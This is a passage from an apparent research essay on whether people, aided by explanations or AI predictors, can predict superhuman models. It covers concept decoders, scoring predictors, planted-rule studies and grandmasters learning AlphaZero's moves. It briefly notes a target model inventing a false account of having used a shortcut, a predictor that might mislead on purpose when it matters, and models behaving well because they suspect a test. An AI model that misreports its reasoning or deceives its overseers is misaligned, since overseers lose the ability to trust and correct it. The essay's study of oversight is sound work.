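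People can also recognise some properties of work they don't understand. The inspector couldn't have judged the machine, but could easily have noticed that the man installing it had broken into the locked pantry. Similarly, a company can check whether an agent used a password that nobody gave it, or kept running after an instruction to stop, without understanding its task. These checks concern boundaries that people set. They work less well if the agent can get round a boundary without leaving a trace in the records, but they require far less human judgement than deciding whether a plan is harmful.

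### When partial prediction still counts as understanding

Someone who can predict a model well on cases similar to a given one understands how the model handles those cases, as long as they also know which cases are similar enough for their predictions to hold. The students who answered "I don't know" when their anchor didn't apply understood a small part of the model in this way, while those who confidently applied a LIME explanation to the wrong cases did not. If nobody can inspect the model, someone must also have tested it across the whole range of similar cases, not just on those closest to the original.

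Knowledge of a component counts toward understanding the model when it lets a person predict how that component affects the model's behavior. Knowledge of the bracket circuit meets this standard because it let researchers predict errors in the model's final output. A researcher who can predict when a unit will activate, but not how that affects the model's output, understands the unit but does not yet understand the model.

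Predicting a property of a model's output isn't always enough to show that people understand the model. The property must be one that someone unfamiliar with the model couldn't predict equally well, which rules out predicting that the output will be in English. People must also be able to recognise the property when it occurs. And the prediction should come from a theory of the model with consequences that people can see for themselves, including the circumstances in which the model would misbehave. An employer who trusts her accountant only because nothing has gone missing so far is relying on his track record. That may be a good reason to keep him, but if she understood him, she could also say what would tempt him to steal.

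## The view that AI systems can do or assist the predicting

Some researchers would have another AI system predict what a superhuman model will do, or help a person predict it. The limits on human predictors would then matter less, because Vinge's principle rules out exact prediction only by a predictor that is worse at the task than the model it is predicting, and because a computer can do in a moment arithmetic that would take a person thousands of years.

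Whether the person ends up understanding the target depends on which part of the work the AI does.

### What is left for the person to understand

If an AI replaces the human predictor, the person may understand almost nothing about the model. Suppose a bank employee asks a second model how the bank's loan model would treat an applicant, and it answers "refuse". She now knows one output in advance and can track how often such answers are right. But she hasn't learned the reasons for the decision and couldn't predict the next one herself. She is in the same position as the physicists with the oracle that Krenn and colleagues imagine.

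An AI can instead investigate the target model and leave the predicting to a person. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent looks for odd behaviour in a target model, edits the prompt, reruns the model and reports which edits changed the behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 kept misdescribing a short function, randomNum(max, min). With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. When the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 in 30 responses to 1 in 30. The agent concluded that names suggesting a range cause the mistake.

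Someone who had read that sentence could guess that "upper" and "lower" would cause trouble too, and Gemma did make the error about 57% of the time with those names. This person can now predict similar cases without the agent, so they understand the model on this narrow point. An investigation costs one or two dollars.

The target can also explain itself. If its explanation is faithful, the person learns the target's criteria without running any experiments, but an unfaithful explanation would mislead the person about those criteria and may make their predictions worse than before.

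A decoder is a separate model that turns the target's internal activity into words, so it doesn't rely on the target's own reports being honest. People can then read a description of numbers they couldn't have interpreted themselves, but unless they can check that description, they have to trust it.

### Turning internal activity into words

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built a decoder at the research organisation Transluce. Their target was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The decoder works like this:

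1. The target processes a text. Partway through the network, it represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. An encoder compares this list with 32,768 learned patterns, which Huang and colleagues call concepts, and keeps only the 16 strongest for each token.
3. The decoder, a copy of the target with some extra trained parameters, receives those concepts and a question in English, such as what the assistant is thinking about.
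4. The decoder answers in words.

The encoder does not receive the question, so it has to pass on concepts that would help with many different questions. It passes on so few that a person can look up which ones were active when the decoder gave an answer. Another AI wrote a short description of each concept after looking at texts that activate it.

The training needs hardly any human labelling. The target reads part of a web page, and the encoder passes its concepts to the decoder, which predicts the next 16 tokens of the page. After 72 million tokens of this training, Huang and colleagues trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married.

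The first stage rewards the decoder for predicting the web page rather than what the target would have written. Huang and colleagues tried the alternative and found it slightly worse. Hubinger had objected that someone could pass Turner's test by getting good at predicting web text, and the same worry applies here.

The decoder did reveal information that the target didn't give when asked. One experiment used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. The decoder was given the target's activity from when the target was reading the prompt, before it replied. When the prompt disguised the request as part of a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action half the time, while every other method, including asking the target, did so less than 30% of the time. On a more complicated trick, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the decoder's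 success rate. But the limit gives people a short list of concepts to check, so on this trick the decoder was more accurate when people could see less of the basis for its answers.

In another experiment, the target had to name a prime number, such as the 9,950th, and the prompt contained a "top-secret shortcut" with the answer. When the researchers asked the target whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to make up a mathematical trick. The decoder reported the shortcut much more often. However, the decoder read the target's activity on the message that contained the shortcut, so it may have detected that the shortcut was present, not that the target used it.

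Some of the decoder's claims are harder to check. The target refused 50 harmful requests, typically citing the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. Huang and colleagues point out that in 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description mentioning legal contexts. They count this as independent evidence because a separate process produced the description. The evidence is weak, though, because the same description covers full stops and references to future events, and a concept that broad might be active on many harmless requests.

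They had a better check on the decoder's answers about an arithmetic mistake. The target often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers about such comparisons. As dates, 9/11 does come after 9/9. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing the target's date-related neurons corrected the error, which is evidence that an association with dates caused it.

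### Scoring a predictor that nobody understands

The best argument for using AI predictors is that people can check their predictions. For example, a person can record an AI's predictions about which requests a model will refuse, run the model on those requests and count how many predictions were right. The person can do this without trusting the predictor, knowing how it works or knowing why the model refuses.

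The count can justify a good deal of confidence. Suppose that a predictor is right about all of $n$ cases drawn at random from those that matter. If its true error rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \dfrac{3}{n}$

After 3,000 predictions without a mistake, a person can be 95% confident that the predictor's error rate is below 0.1%, provided that later cases resemble those in the test. The person doesn't need to be good at the target's task. For example, someone who could never have found Deep Blue's move can still check whether it matches a written prediction.

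Critics object that this leads to a regress. If people rely on a second system because they can't understand the first, someone still has to understand the second, and using a third system to predict it raises the same problem. Turner tried to stop the regress by allowing only helpers that developers could themselves predict. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case, an "explanation" that copies the target's parameters. It allows perfect simulation, but a person who received it would understand very little.

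People can decide whether to rely on an AI predictor by scoring its predictions against what the target model does. This avoids a regress in which each predictor needs another AI to predict it. A sailor can likewise find out how far to trust a barometer by keeping a log of its readings and the weather that followed. But the log doesn't explain the weather, and an AI predictor can score well without anyone understanding the target model.

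Scoring has limits even as a test of reliability, because someone must decide whether each prediction was correct. This is easy for yes-or-no answers but harder for paragraphs of text. Huang and colleagues used another model, GPT-5-mini, to judge the predictions, so its judgements need checking too. People can check a sample of them, but only if they can recognise what they are looking for.

Unlike a barometer, an AI predictor could have a motive to mislead the people relying on it. It might be accurate in every test and then wrong on purpose when it mattered, so a clean record wouldn't rule out deception. Vinge's principle also applies to machines, so a predictor that could name every answer of a superhuman model would be superhuman at the same task. People would then have two such systems to worry about. A weaker and better-understood predictor might be enough if it only had to predict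 a property of the output, such as whether the model will use a password that nobody gave it.

A practical difficulty, which Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, is that anyone who can run the target model to score a prediction could have done so without the predictor. People most need help with questions that running the model doesn't settle, such as whether it behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues defend scored tests as a proxy for these questions, on the grounds that people have less reason to trust a tool on them if it fails on questions with known answers.

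Agents are an important exception. If an agent is about to sell a company's warehouse, the company wants a prediction beforehand and can't rerun the sale to get one. The company can still score each prediction afterwards and build a record over many irreversible decisions.

### Whether explanations help AI predictors

Besides scoring AI predictors for accuracy, researchers use them to measure how much explanations help. Early results were poor. Mills and colleagues wrote yes-or-no questions on twelve topics related to safety, such as power-seeking and hiring decisions, and had GPT-4 predict how two small language models would answer. They chose questions with no objectively correct answer so that GPT-4 couldn't score well from subject knowledge alone. For each question, they gave GPT-4 ten similar questions with the target model's answers, either alone or with one of four kinds of explanation.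 Averaged over all topics, none of the four kinds reliably improved its predictions.

GPT-4 could use some explanations. When Mills and colleagues replaced the target with a simple formula and described the formula in words, GPT-4's average error (where zero means perfect predictions) fell from 0.54 to 0.30. When they gave it the formula's actual weights, the error fell to 0.16. So the explanations of the real models probably contained little that GPT-4 could use.

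Ten people also did part of the test, with the same examples and explanations. Overall, the explanations made no clear difference to their predictions either, and GPT-4 predicted better than they did on almost every topic. But on hiring decisions, the target's own rationales and lists of influential words helped the people and not GPT-4. So an explanation that doesn't help an AI predictor may still help a person.

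Mayne and colleagues got more encouraging results. They tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most cases came from tables of facts about patients, employees or bank customers, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two facts. Five AI predictors did counterfactual simulation on these pairs, with and without the target's explanations. Every target's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gains were 11% to 36.5%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the predictors' mistakes.

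An explanation could help just by describing the case well, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better for all five families, even when the outside model was stronger, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain. For the GPT-5 models, self-explanations produced a normalized gain of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for outside explanations. Across the families, outside explanations achieved roughly nine-tenths of the gain from self-explanations, so most of the benefit came from information that another capable model would also have included.

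*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reports a similar pattern for questions about short passages. Showing an AI predictor the target's step-by-step reasoning raised the predictor's exact-match accuracy by 18 to 24 points, whereas explanations written after the answer added only 3 to 4. But about three-quarters of the gain remained when the predictor used the reasoning of one target, Llama-3-8B, to predict other models. In one example, the reasoning stated that the passage never mentions the office in the new question, which would help predict any careful reader's answer.

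Some explanations misled the predictors. In Mayne and colleagues' study, between 5.8% and 15.1% of self-explanations, depending on the model, left all five predictors with the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car had to either continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

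Using several AI predictors gives little protection against an explanation like that. If five predictors were each wrong on 20% of cases and their mistakes were independent, all five would be wrong together on only about 0.03% of cases. The actual rate was hundreds of times higher. Some of these shared errors occur because the target models answer inconsistently, which no explanation could fix, but Mayne and colleagues estimate that inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from perfect prediction in the two models they checked.

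### Predictors that solve the task themselves

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, from September 2026, casts doubt on what such experiments measure. Four language models received examples with explanations and then predicted the outputs of small classifiers on new texts. The classifiers did tasks such as guessing people's professions from short biographies.

As in Hase and Bansal's test, half the classifier's outputs were wrong, so always giving the true answer would score 50%. Yet on several datasets, predictors scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the names of the categories. If $e$ is the share of the classifier's mistakes that a predictor matches, then even one that matched all the correct outputs would need

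$0.5 + 0.5e = 0.7 \;\Rightarrow\; e = 0.4$

Such predictors matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier, presumably because the same texts were hard for both. If a biography makes a physician sound like a surgeon, two models may well both label the person a surgeon.

Adding explanations usually changed the predictions only slightly. Three of the four predictors improved a little, and the fourth got slightly worse. The content of an explanation often seemed to make little difference. On one set of medical professions, one method linked dentists to dentistry and teeth, while another treated words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". The predictors' average score was the same with either method. Explicitly telling the predictors to simulate the classifier generally made their predictions worse.

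When the category names were visible, the test mostly measured the predictor's knowledge of the task. Hiding the names, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0", kept the predictor from solving the task directly, but explanations could then score well by revealing the names. A dummy explanation that only told the predictor what each hidden category was beat every real method that explained the classifier through concepts, although it contained no information about how the classifier works.

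Predictors still seem to use the explanations, since the gains were statistically significant. The gains were clearest for emotions that are easily confused, such as anger and annoyance, where predictors couldn't rely as much on knowing the answer. The study also recommends including more of the classifier's mistakes in the test, since those distinguish it from any other competent model.

### Why strong predictors can do worse with help

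Karvonen and colleagues found that the same explanations helped the weakest AI predictors and hurt the strongest. They trained two models on tens of thousands of their agent's reports, so that each would explain its own behaviour and name the edits that would change it. Five AI predictors, from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, then read a model's explanations and judged whether particular edits would change that model's behaviour. Explanations from the same models before this training made no difference.

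The trained models had learned to give confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. These explanations still helped a weak predictor, because it had little other information. A strong predictor could already infer a lot from the conversation itself, and a confident but wrong explanation could lead it to abandon a correct answer.

A theorem in *Pando* (2026), by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, helps to explain why the results vary so much. Suppose that a predictor already has some examples, the new case and perhaps an explanation, and then receives the output of another tool. For an ideal predictor,

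$0 \leq \text{accuracy with the tool} - \text{accuracy without it} \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} I}$

where $I$ is the information that the tool adds about the target's answer, beyond what the predictor already had. If the tool adds nothing new, there is no gain, however accurate its output is. The same reasoning applies to adding an explanation.

Mayne and colleagues' explanations had a good chance of adding useful information, because their cases consisted of a few facts and at most two of them changed. An explanation that named the decisive fact therefore often applied directly to the change. Karvonen and colleagues used long, messy conversations in which the edit might be a single phrase that the explanation never mentioned. In the classifier study, the explanations were about other texts, and the predictors already knew a lot about the task.

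The theorem also implies that help can't hurt an ideal predictor, which can ignore whatever is useless, but real predictors can't always identify what to ignore. When Karvonen and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of a target's internal activity, Gemini's chance of rating a true claim above a false one fell from 79% to 65%.

A gain measured with weak predictors may disappear with strong ones. This matters for superhuman models because their overseers would presumably use the strongest predictors they trusted.

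### Models with planted rules

Nobody knows for certain whether an explanation of an ordinary model is faithful. To avoid this problem, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to answer yes or no according to hidden rules that the researchers had chosen. Each rule used between one and four of the ten facts in each case. In one scenario, a model would break a policy if oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70.

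A third of the models also learned to explain their real rule. Another third learned to give a false explanation based on entirely different facts, such as whether the user was authorised, and the rest learned no explanation. For each model, an AI predictor saw ten cases with the model's answers and wrote down the rule it thought the model was following. A second AI applied that rule to 90 new cases. On average, it got these percentages right:

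| What the predictor had besides the ten answers | Model gives no explanation | Model explains truthfully | Model explains falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| A sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

Gradients measure how much the model's answer would change if each fact in the input changed slightly, and relevance patching refines the same idea. Where explanations were absent or false, these methods added about 3 to 5 points. Where explanations were true, the methods also beat the ten answers alone, but reading the explanations worked better. However, a person usually doesn't know whether a model's explanations are true, and relying on a false one was slightly worse than having none.

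The other tools were no real help. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into features that people can label. Zhong and colleagues found that tools like this mostly detected which facts were in the input, while gradients detected which facts affected the decision. Relevance patching also had a larger advantage in identifying which facts the rule used. When models gave no explanation, it raised the predictor's score on this task from about 62 to 78 out of 100. Working out the exact thresholds from ten examples was harder.

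Even these small models were hard to predict. With one-fact rules, most methods were over 92% accurate, but with four-fact rules they all fell to between 56% and 61%. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI research agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the predictor. After 78 experiments, its best predictor was only one or two percentage points more accurate than relevance patching.

An overseer could copy the design's requirement that the first AI write its rule in plain language and be scored on that written rule. If the rule scores well, a person can read it and apply it without help. The regress then matters little, because the person doesn't have to understand the AI that found the rule, just as a student can use Kepler's laws without knowing how Kepler thought of them. This works only if a rule short enough to read predicts the target well, which may not be true of a large model.

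### Reading causes from internal activity

Karvonen and colleagues tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation with a target model and judged whether a proposed edit would change the target's behaviour. It could consult one of three tools that read the target's internal activity. One was a sparse autoencoder, another produced descriptions in ordinary English, and the third, like Huang and colleagues' decoder, answered questions in words. None of the tools improved the judgements of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

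The tools usually detected both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but they hardly ever connected the two. Of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the English descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only three. In one failure, Gemma looked up a Twitch streamer, "xqc", whom the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would have no effect. Without the descriptions, Opus had leaned towards the correct answer.

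Similar tools have done well at finding secrets that researchers planted in a model by narrow training. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted secret shows up as something that isn't in the conversation. For instance, a model trained to conceal a word may show activity related to that word when nobody has mentioned it. With ordinary behaviour, the cause is already in the prompt, and it is hard to tell which part of the prompt matters.

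Both studies suggest that listing what is active inside a model isn't enough to predict its behavior, and that a useful tool must show what affects the output. Gradients partly show this, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't test them. A tool that traces a model's circuits did no better than the sparse autoencoder on the planted rules, so following causes more closely may not help.

### Models that predict themselves

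A model might have information about itself that no outside predictor could find. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Both improved considerably, including on kinds of conversation not in their training, and became about as accurate as Opus, which made its predictions by reading the same conversations.

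To test whether this came from self-knowledge, the researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict each other, using the same data that each target had received about itself. Each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself. Qwen had apparently learned about its own behaviour from the examples, and Llama could learn just as much from them.

This does not necessarily conflict with Mayne and colleagues' finding that self-explanations beat outsiders' explanations, because the two studies tested different things. Mayne and colleagues compared explanations from models with no special training, and the outside models were given only the target's answer to one case. Karvonen and colleagues gave outside models more than 20,000 training examples about the target, which might offset a small advantage from the target's self-knowledge. They suggest that such an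 advantage could also be fragile, or could appear only with more training data than they used. Other researchers found such an advantage for the same pair of models on a narrower task.

Training a model to explain itself can also change the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The training examples describe the model before training, so the trained model may end up explaining a slightly different version of itself. Karvonen and colleagues largely prevented this in Qwen3-8B by penalising changes to its ordinary responses, but the model's predictions didn't improve.

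If a model is only slightly better at predicting its own behaviour than another model that has studied it, a person who distrusts the first model loses little accuracy by asking the second. The second model may be less likely to give misleading predictions about the first, and the person can score its predictions in the same way.

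## Whether explanations and teaching make people better predictors

Vinge's principle describes a limit on what people can predict with their existing abilities, so explanations that improve those abilities could raise it. Most experiments on whether explanations do this have used small or outdated models, but one study tried to teach world chess champions to find the moves of a superhuman program.

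### Early experiments with small models

In 2020 Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had studied some computer science or statistics. The first two were LIME and anchors. The third used prototypes, which show the known case that the model treats as most similar to the new one. The fourth showed step-by-step edits to an input until the model's output flipped. The fifth combined the other four.

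Across 2,166 responses, explanations produced a statistically significant improvement in only two settings. LIME raised the students' accuracy on the income data by about 11 points, and prototypes raised it by 9.5 points in counterfactual tests, each with a margin of error of about nine points. No method significantly improved accuracy on film reviews. The two successes are tentative because Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and about one would have looked significant by chance even if no explanation worked.

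An explanation can be true of one input and still not help people predict the model's output on another. In one item, the model had rated a review positive, and the anchor listed a single word, "bittersweet", as sufficient for that rating. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the anchor's rule no longer applied and gave the students no hint that the model now rated the review negative. Only 7 of the 13 responses to this item were right, and no kind of explanation raised accuracy above the first round.

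Memory may have been part of the problem. In the forward test, the students couldn't look back at the explained examples while predicting, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. Weeks of study might have helped them more than one sitting.

The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model had produced its output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate predictions. The combined explanations were among the highest rated, but on the income data they raised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

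### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

Someone who can predict a model should be well placed to notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018) tested this on 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw a black box. The two-fact and eight-fact models gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so the groups differed mainly in how the model looked to them.

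Participants who saw two weights were best at predicting what price the model would give. Those who saw eight were worst, worse even than those who saw none. By Lipton's standard, a sum of eight terms is about as simulatable as a model can be, since anyone with a pencil could work it out in a few minutes. Most participants presumably guessed instead, and the extra numbers seem to have made their guesses worse.

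The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom without adjusting for the number of bedrooms per bathroom, so its price was far too high. Participants who could see the model's weights could have foreseen this, but they stayed closer to its price than those who couldn't see them, and so made worse estimates. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

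Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the strange layout. In a later experiment they added a note that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected the model better when they had written down their own estimate before seeing the model.

Both remedies are easy to apply, but they suit a task that ordinary people can do. A participant can tell that three bathrooms are too many for the apartment. With a superhuman model, people may be unable to write down a useful estimate of their own, and nobody may know which cases need a warning note.

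### Confidence that grows faster than accuracy

Language models can explain themselves in ordinary prose, which people might find easier to use than a table of weights. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. A volunteer saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. In a second round, volunteers also had GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Their accuracy depended much more on the follow-up than on the explanation:

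| How the follow-up was made | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written freely by an AI model | 53% | 53% |
| An assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| A key term swapped for a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| A word such as "all" changed to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| All follow-ups | 61.4% | 63.4% |

With about 700 predictions in each round, chance could easily produce a difference of two points, so the experiment doesn't establish that the explanations helped. The volunteers did worst when the follow-up reversed an assumption, for example by supposing that France had a president instead of a king. In those cases they scored below the 50% or so they would have got by tossing a coin, so they must have had some expectation about GPT-4 that was wrong more often than right, and the explanations did little to correct it.

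Their confidence changed far more. On a scale from 1 to 5, it rose from 3.21 without explanations to 4.38 with them.

This matters because people use their confidence to decide what to check. Suppose a manager mispredicts an AI agent as often as these volunteers mispredicted GPT-4, and reviews its work only when she is unsure what it will do. Suppose also that she is unsure half the time, and is equally likely to be wrong whether or not she feels sure. Of every 100 cases, she mispredicts about 39, and about 19 of those go unreviewed. Explanations reduce her mispredictions to 37. But if they also leave her unsure only a tenth of the time, 33 of those go unreviewed, which makes the agent more dangerous to her even though she predicts it slightly better.

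Anchors had the opposite effect on the students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study. The students made no more correct predictions than before, but they learned when to answer "I don't know". That may be more useful to a person overseeing a model than two points of accuracy.

The volunteers' written reasons suggest what went wrong. Explanations helped when they gave a rule that also answered the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned that American schools provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer could use the eligibility rule to predict the next answer. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant to the follow-up. After reading GPT-4's comparison of mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one, inferring that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

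Explanations helped AI predictors much more than they helped people. Across explanations from three language models, a stronger AI predictor improved by about 15 points on average and a weaker one by about 30. The comparison with people isn't exact, partly because the AI predictors could decline to guess. Still, on the questions that people answered, an AI predictor agreed with them only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses. Mayne and colleagues' encouraging results came entirely from AI predictors, so they may not apply to people.

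### Guessing where a model will succeed

People often need to know only whether a model's answer will be right, not what it will be. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people make this prediction. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, literature and law.

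For most pairs of questions picked at random, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed regular patterns. A small language model could predict from the text which pairs would lead to a change, and it did this better than larger and newer models.

Vafa and colleagues used these patterns to work out which questions people would hand over to particular models. If $b(x)$ is a person's belief that the model will answer question $x$ correctly, the person might use the model whenever

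$b(x) > \tau$

where the threshold $\tau$ is higher when mistakes cost more. When mistakes were cheap, larger models suited people's expectations better. When mistakes were expensive the trend reversed, and a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people would choose for it. A short interaction had made people too confident.

They give an imaginary example of how this can happen. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, fails at the easier single-variable kind. People who try the first model use it only for arithmetic, where it is always right. People who try the second see it solve a hard problem, conclude that it can do all mathematics, and use it for everything. If they ask equal numbers of all three kinds of question, the second model is right only two-thirds of the time, although it can do everything the first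 can and more.

The inference would be sound for a human student, who could hardly have learned the harder kind of calculus without learning the easier kind. Apparently nobody tried the ring attack on KataGo for years, which suggests that Go players may have made a similar inference about it.

Models have improved greatly since 2024 and now make few mistakes on questions like those in the study. They make their mistakes on harder work, and it is still unclear whether people judge them well there. Vafa and colleagues also argue that the best model is the one whose successes people can most reliably infer, so a developer could try to build models that fail where people expect them to.

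### Teaching grandmasters to find AlphaZero's moves

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could read many human chess concepts out of its network. Human and machine concepts may overlap less where they matter most to playing strength. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess model, which plays at grandmaster strength. They could identify human concepts in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

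Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity, and found candidates like this:

1. AlphaZero searches a position by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers record the line of play it prefers and some lines it considers worse.
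2. The network represents every position along these lines as a long list of numbers, $z$.
3. The researchers look for a set of weights, $v$, that gives the preferred line a score at least as high as the worse line at every step $t$.
4. Among the sets of weights that do this, they take the one with the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of the weights at zero.

In symbols, they solve

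$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t$

where $z_t^{+}$ comes from the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ from a worse one. The resulting $v$ stands for something that AlphaZero's plan has more of, such as well-placed pieces. For things that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the researchers reverse the inequality.

This produces many candidates, most of them familiar or useless. To find advanced ideas, the researchers started from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether an early version of AlphaZero could learn each concept, using one that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating that concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. As a control, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's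 games, which helped less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

Last, the researchers filtered the concepts for novelty. They tried to reconstruct each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This eliminated 27% of the remaining concepts.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in three phases. They first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each, with four puzzles per concept. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

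| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the last figure as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. It also reports that players often named AlphaZero's move while thinking aloud about a puzzle and then chose another. The scores therefore understate how often players thought of AlphaZero's move, though thinking of a move among several candidates is much easier than knowing that a stronger player will choose it.

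One of the puzzles shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This detour looks pointless, but the pawn's advance weakens the cover around Black's king, which makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen several moves later. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster's score on the concept behind this puzzle rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

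The players together matched AlphaZero on 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, got worse on two and stayed the same on three. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the published counts imply at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would still be more than twice its standard error, so it probably isn't luck, but the evidence is weaker than the reported error suggests.

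It is also unclear what the players learned. The AI pupil's test used random positions as a control, but the grandmasters' test had no control group because all four were taught. After seeing about a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might simply start looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they point out that players at this level already look for surprising moves routinely. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would show whether players learned what they were taught or only to look for stranger moves, but it might be hard to recruit enough players of this strength.

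The players became better at predicting a superhuman program after studying no more than 16 examples each, even if they learned only to look for stranger moves. The teaching improved their predictions by improving their chess, which fits Vinge's principle, because a player who finds AlphaZero's move can also play it.

The players still missed more than half of the final puzzles. These figures aren't a general rate of agreement with AlphaZero, because the researchers selected positions where it plays in ways that people don't. In an ordinary position, a grandmaster would surely match it more often. But the researchers had also discarded nearly all the concepts they found, and the pupils were the best players alive. Doctors learning to predict a superhuman medical model would have fewer clear-cut puzzles to learn from, and most of them wouldn't be as exceptional in their field as these players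 are in chess.

No one ended up with a theory of AlphaZero that they could write down. Schut and colleagues offer only rough descriptions of the concepts, which they say may be incomplete. The grandmasters seem able to predict AlphaZero's moves without being able to say why it chooses them.

### A model that teaches its user

The grandmasters learned from fixed examples. Schut and colleagues suggest that players might learn more if they could try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replied. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* goes further and proposes that a language model should do the teaching itself. In agentic interpretability, the model holds a long conversation with its user, tracks what the user knows and has misunderstood, and adapts its explanations accordingly, while the user forms a better picture of the model.

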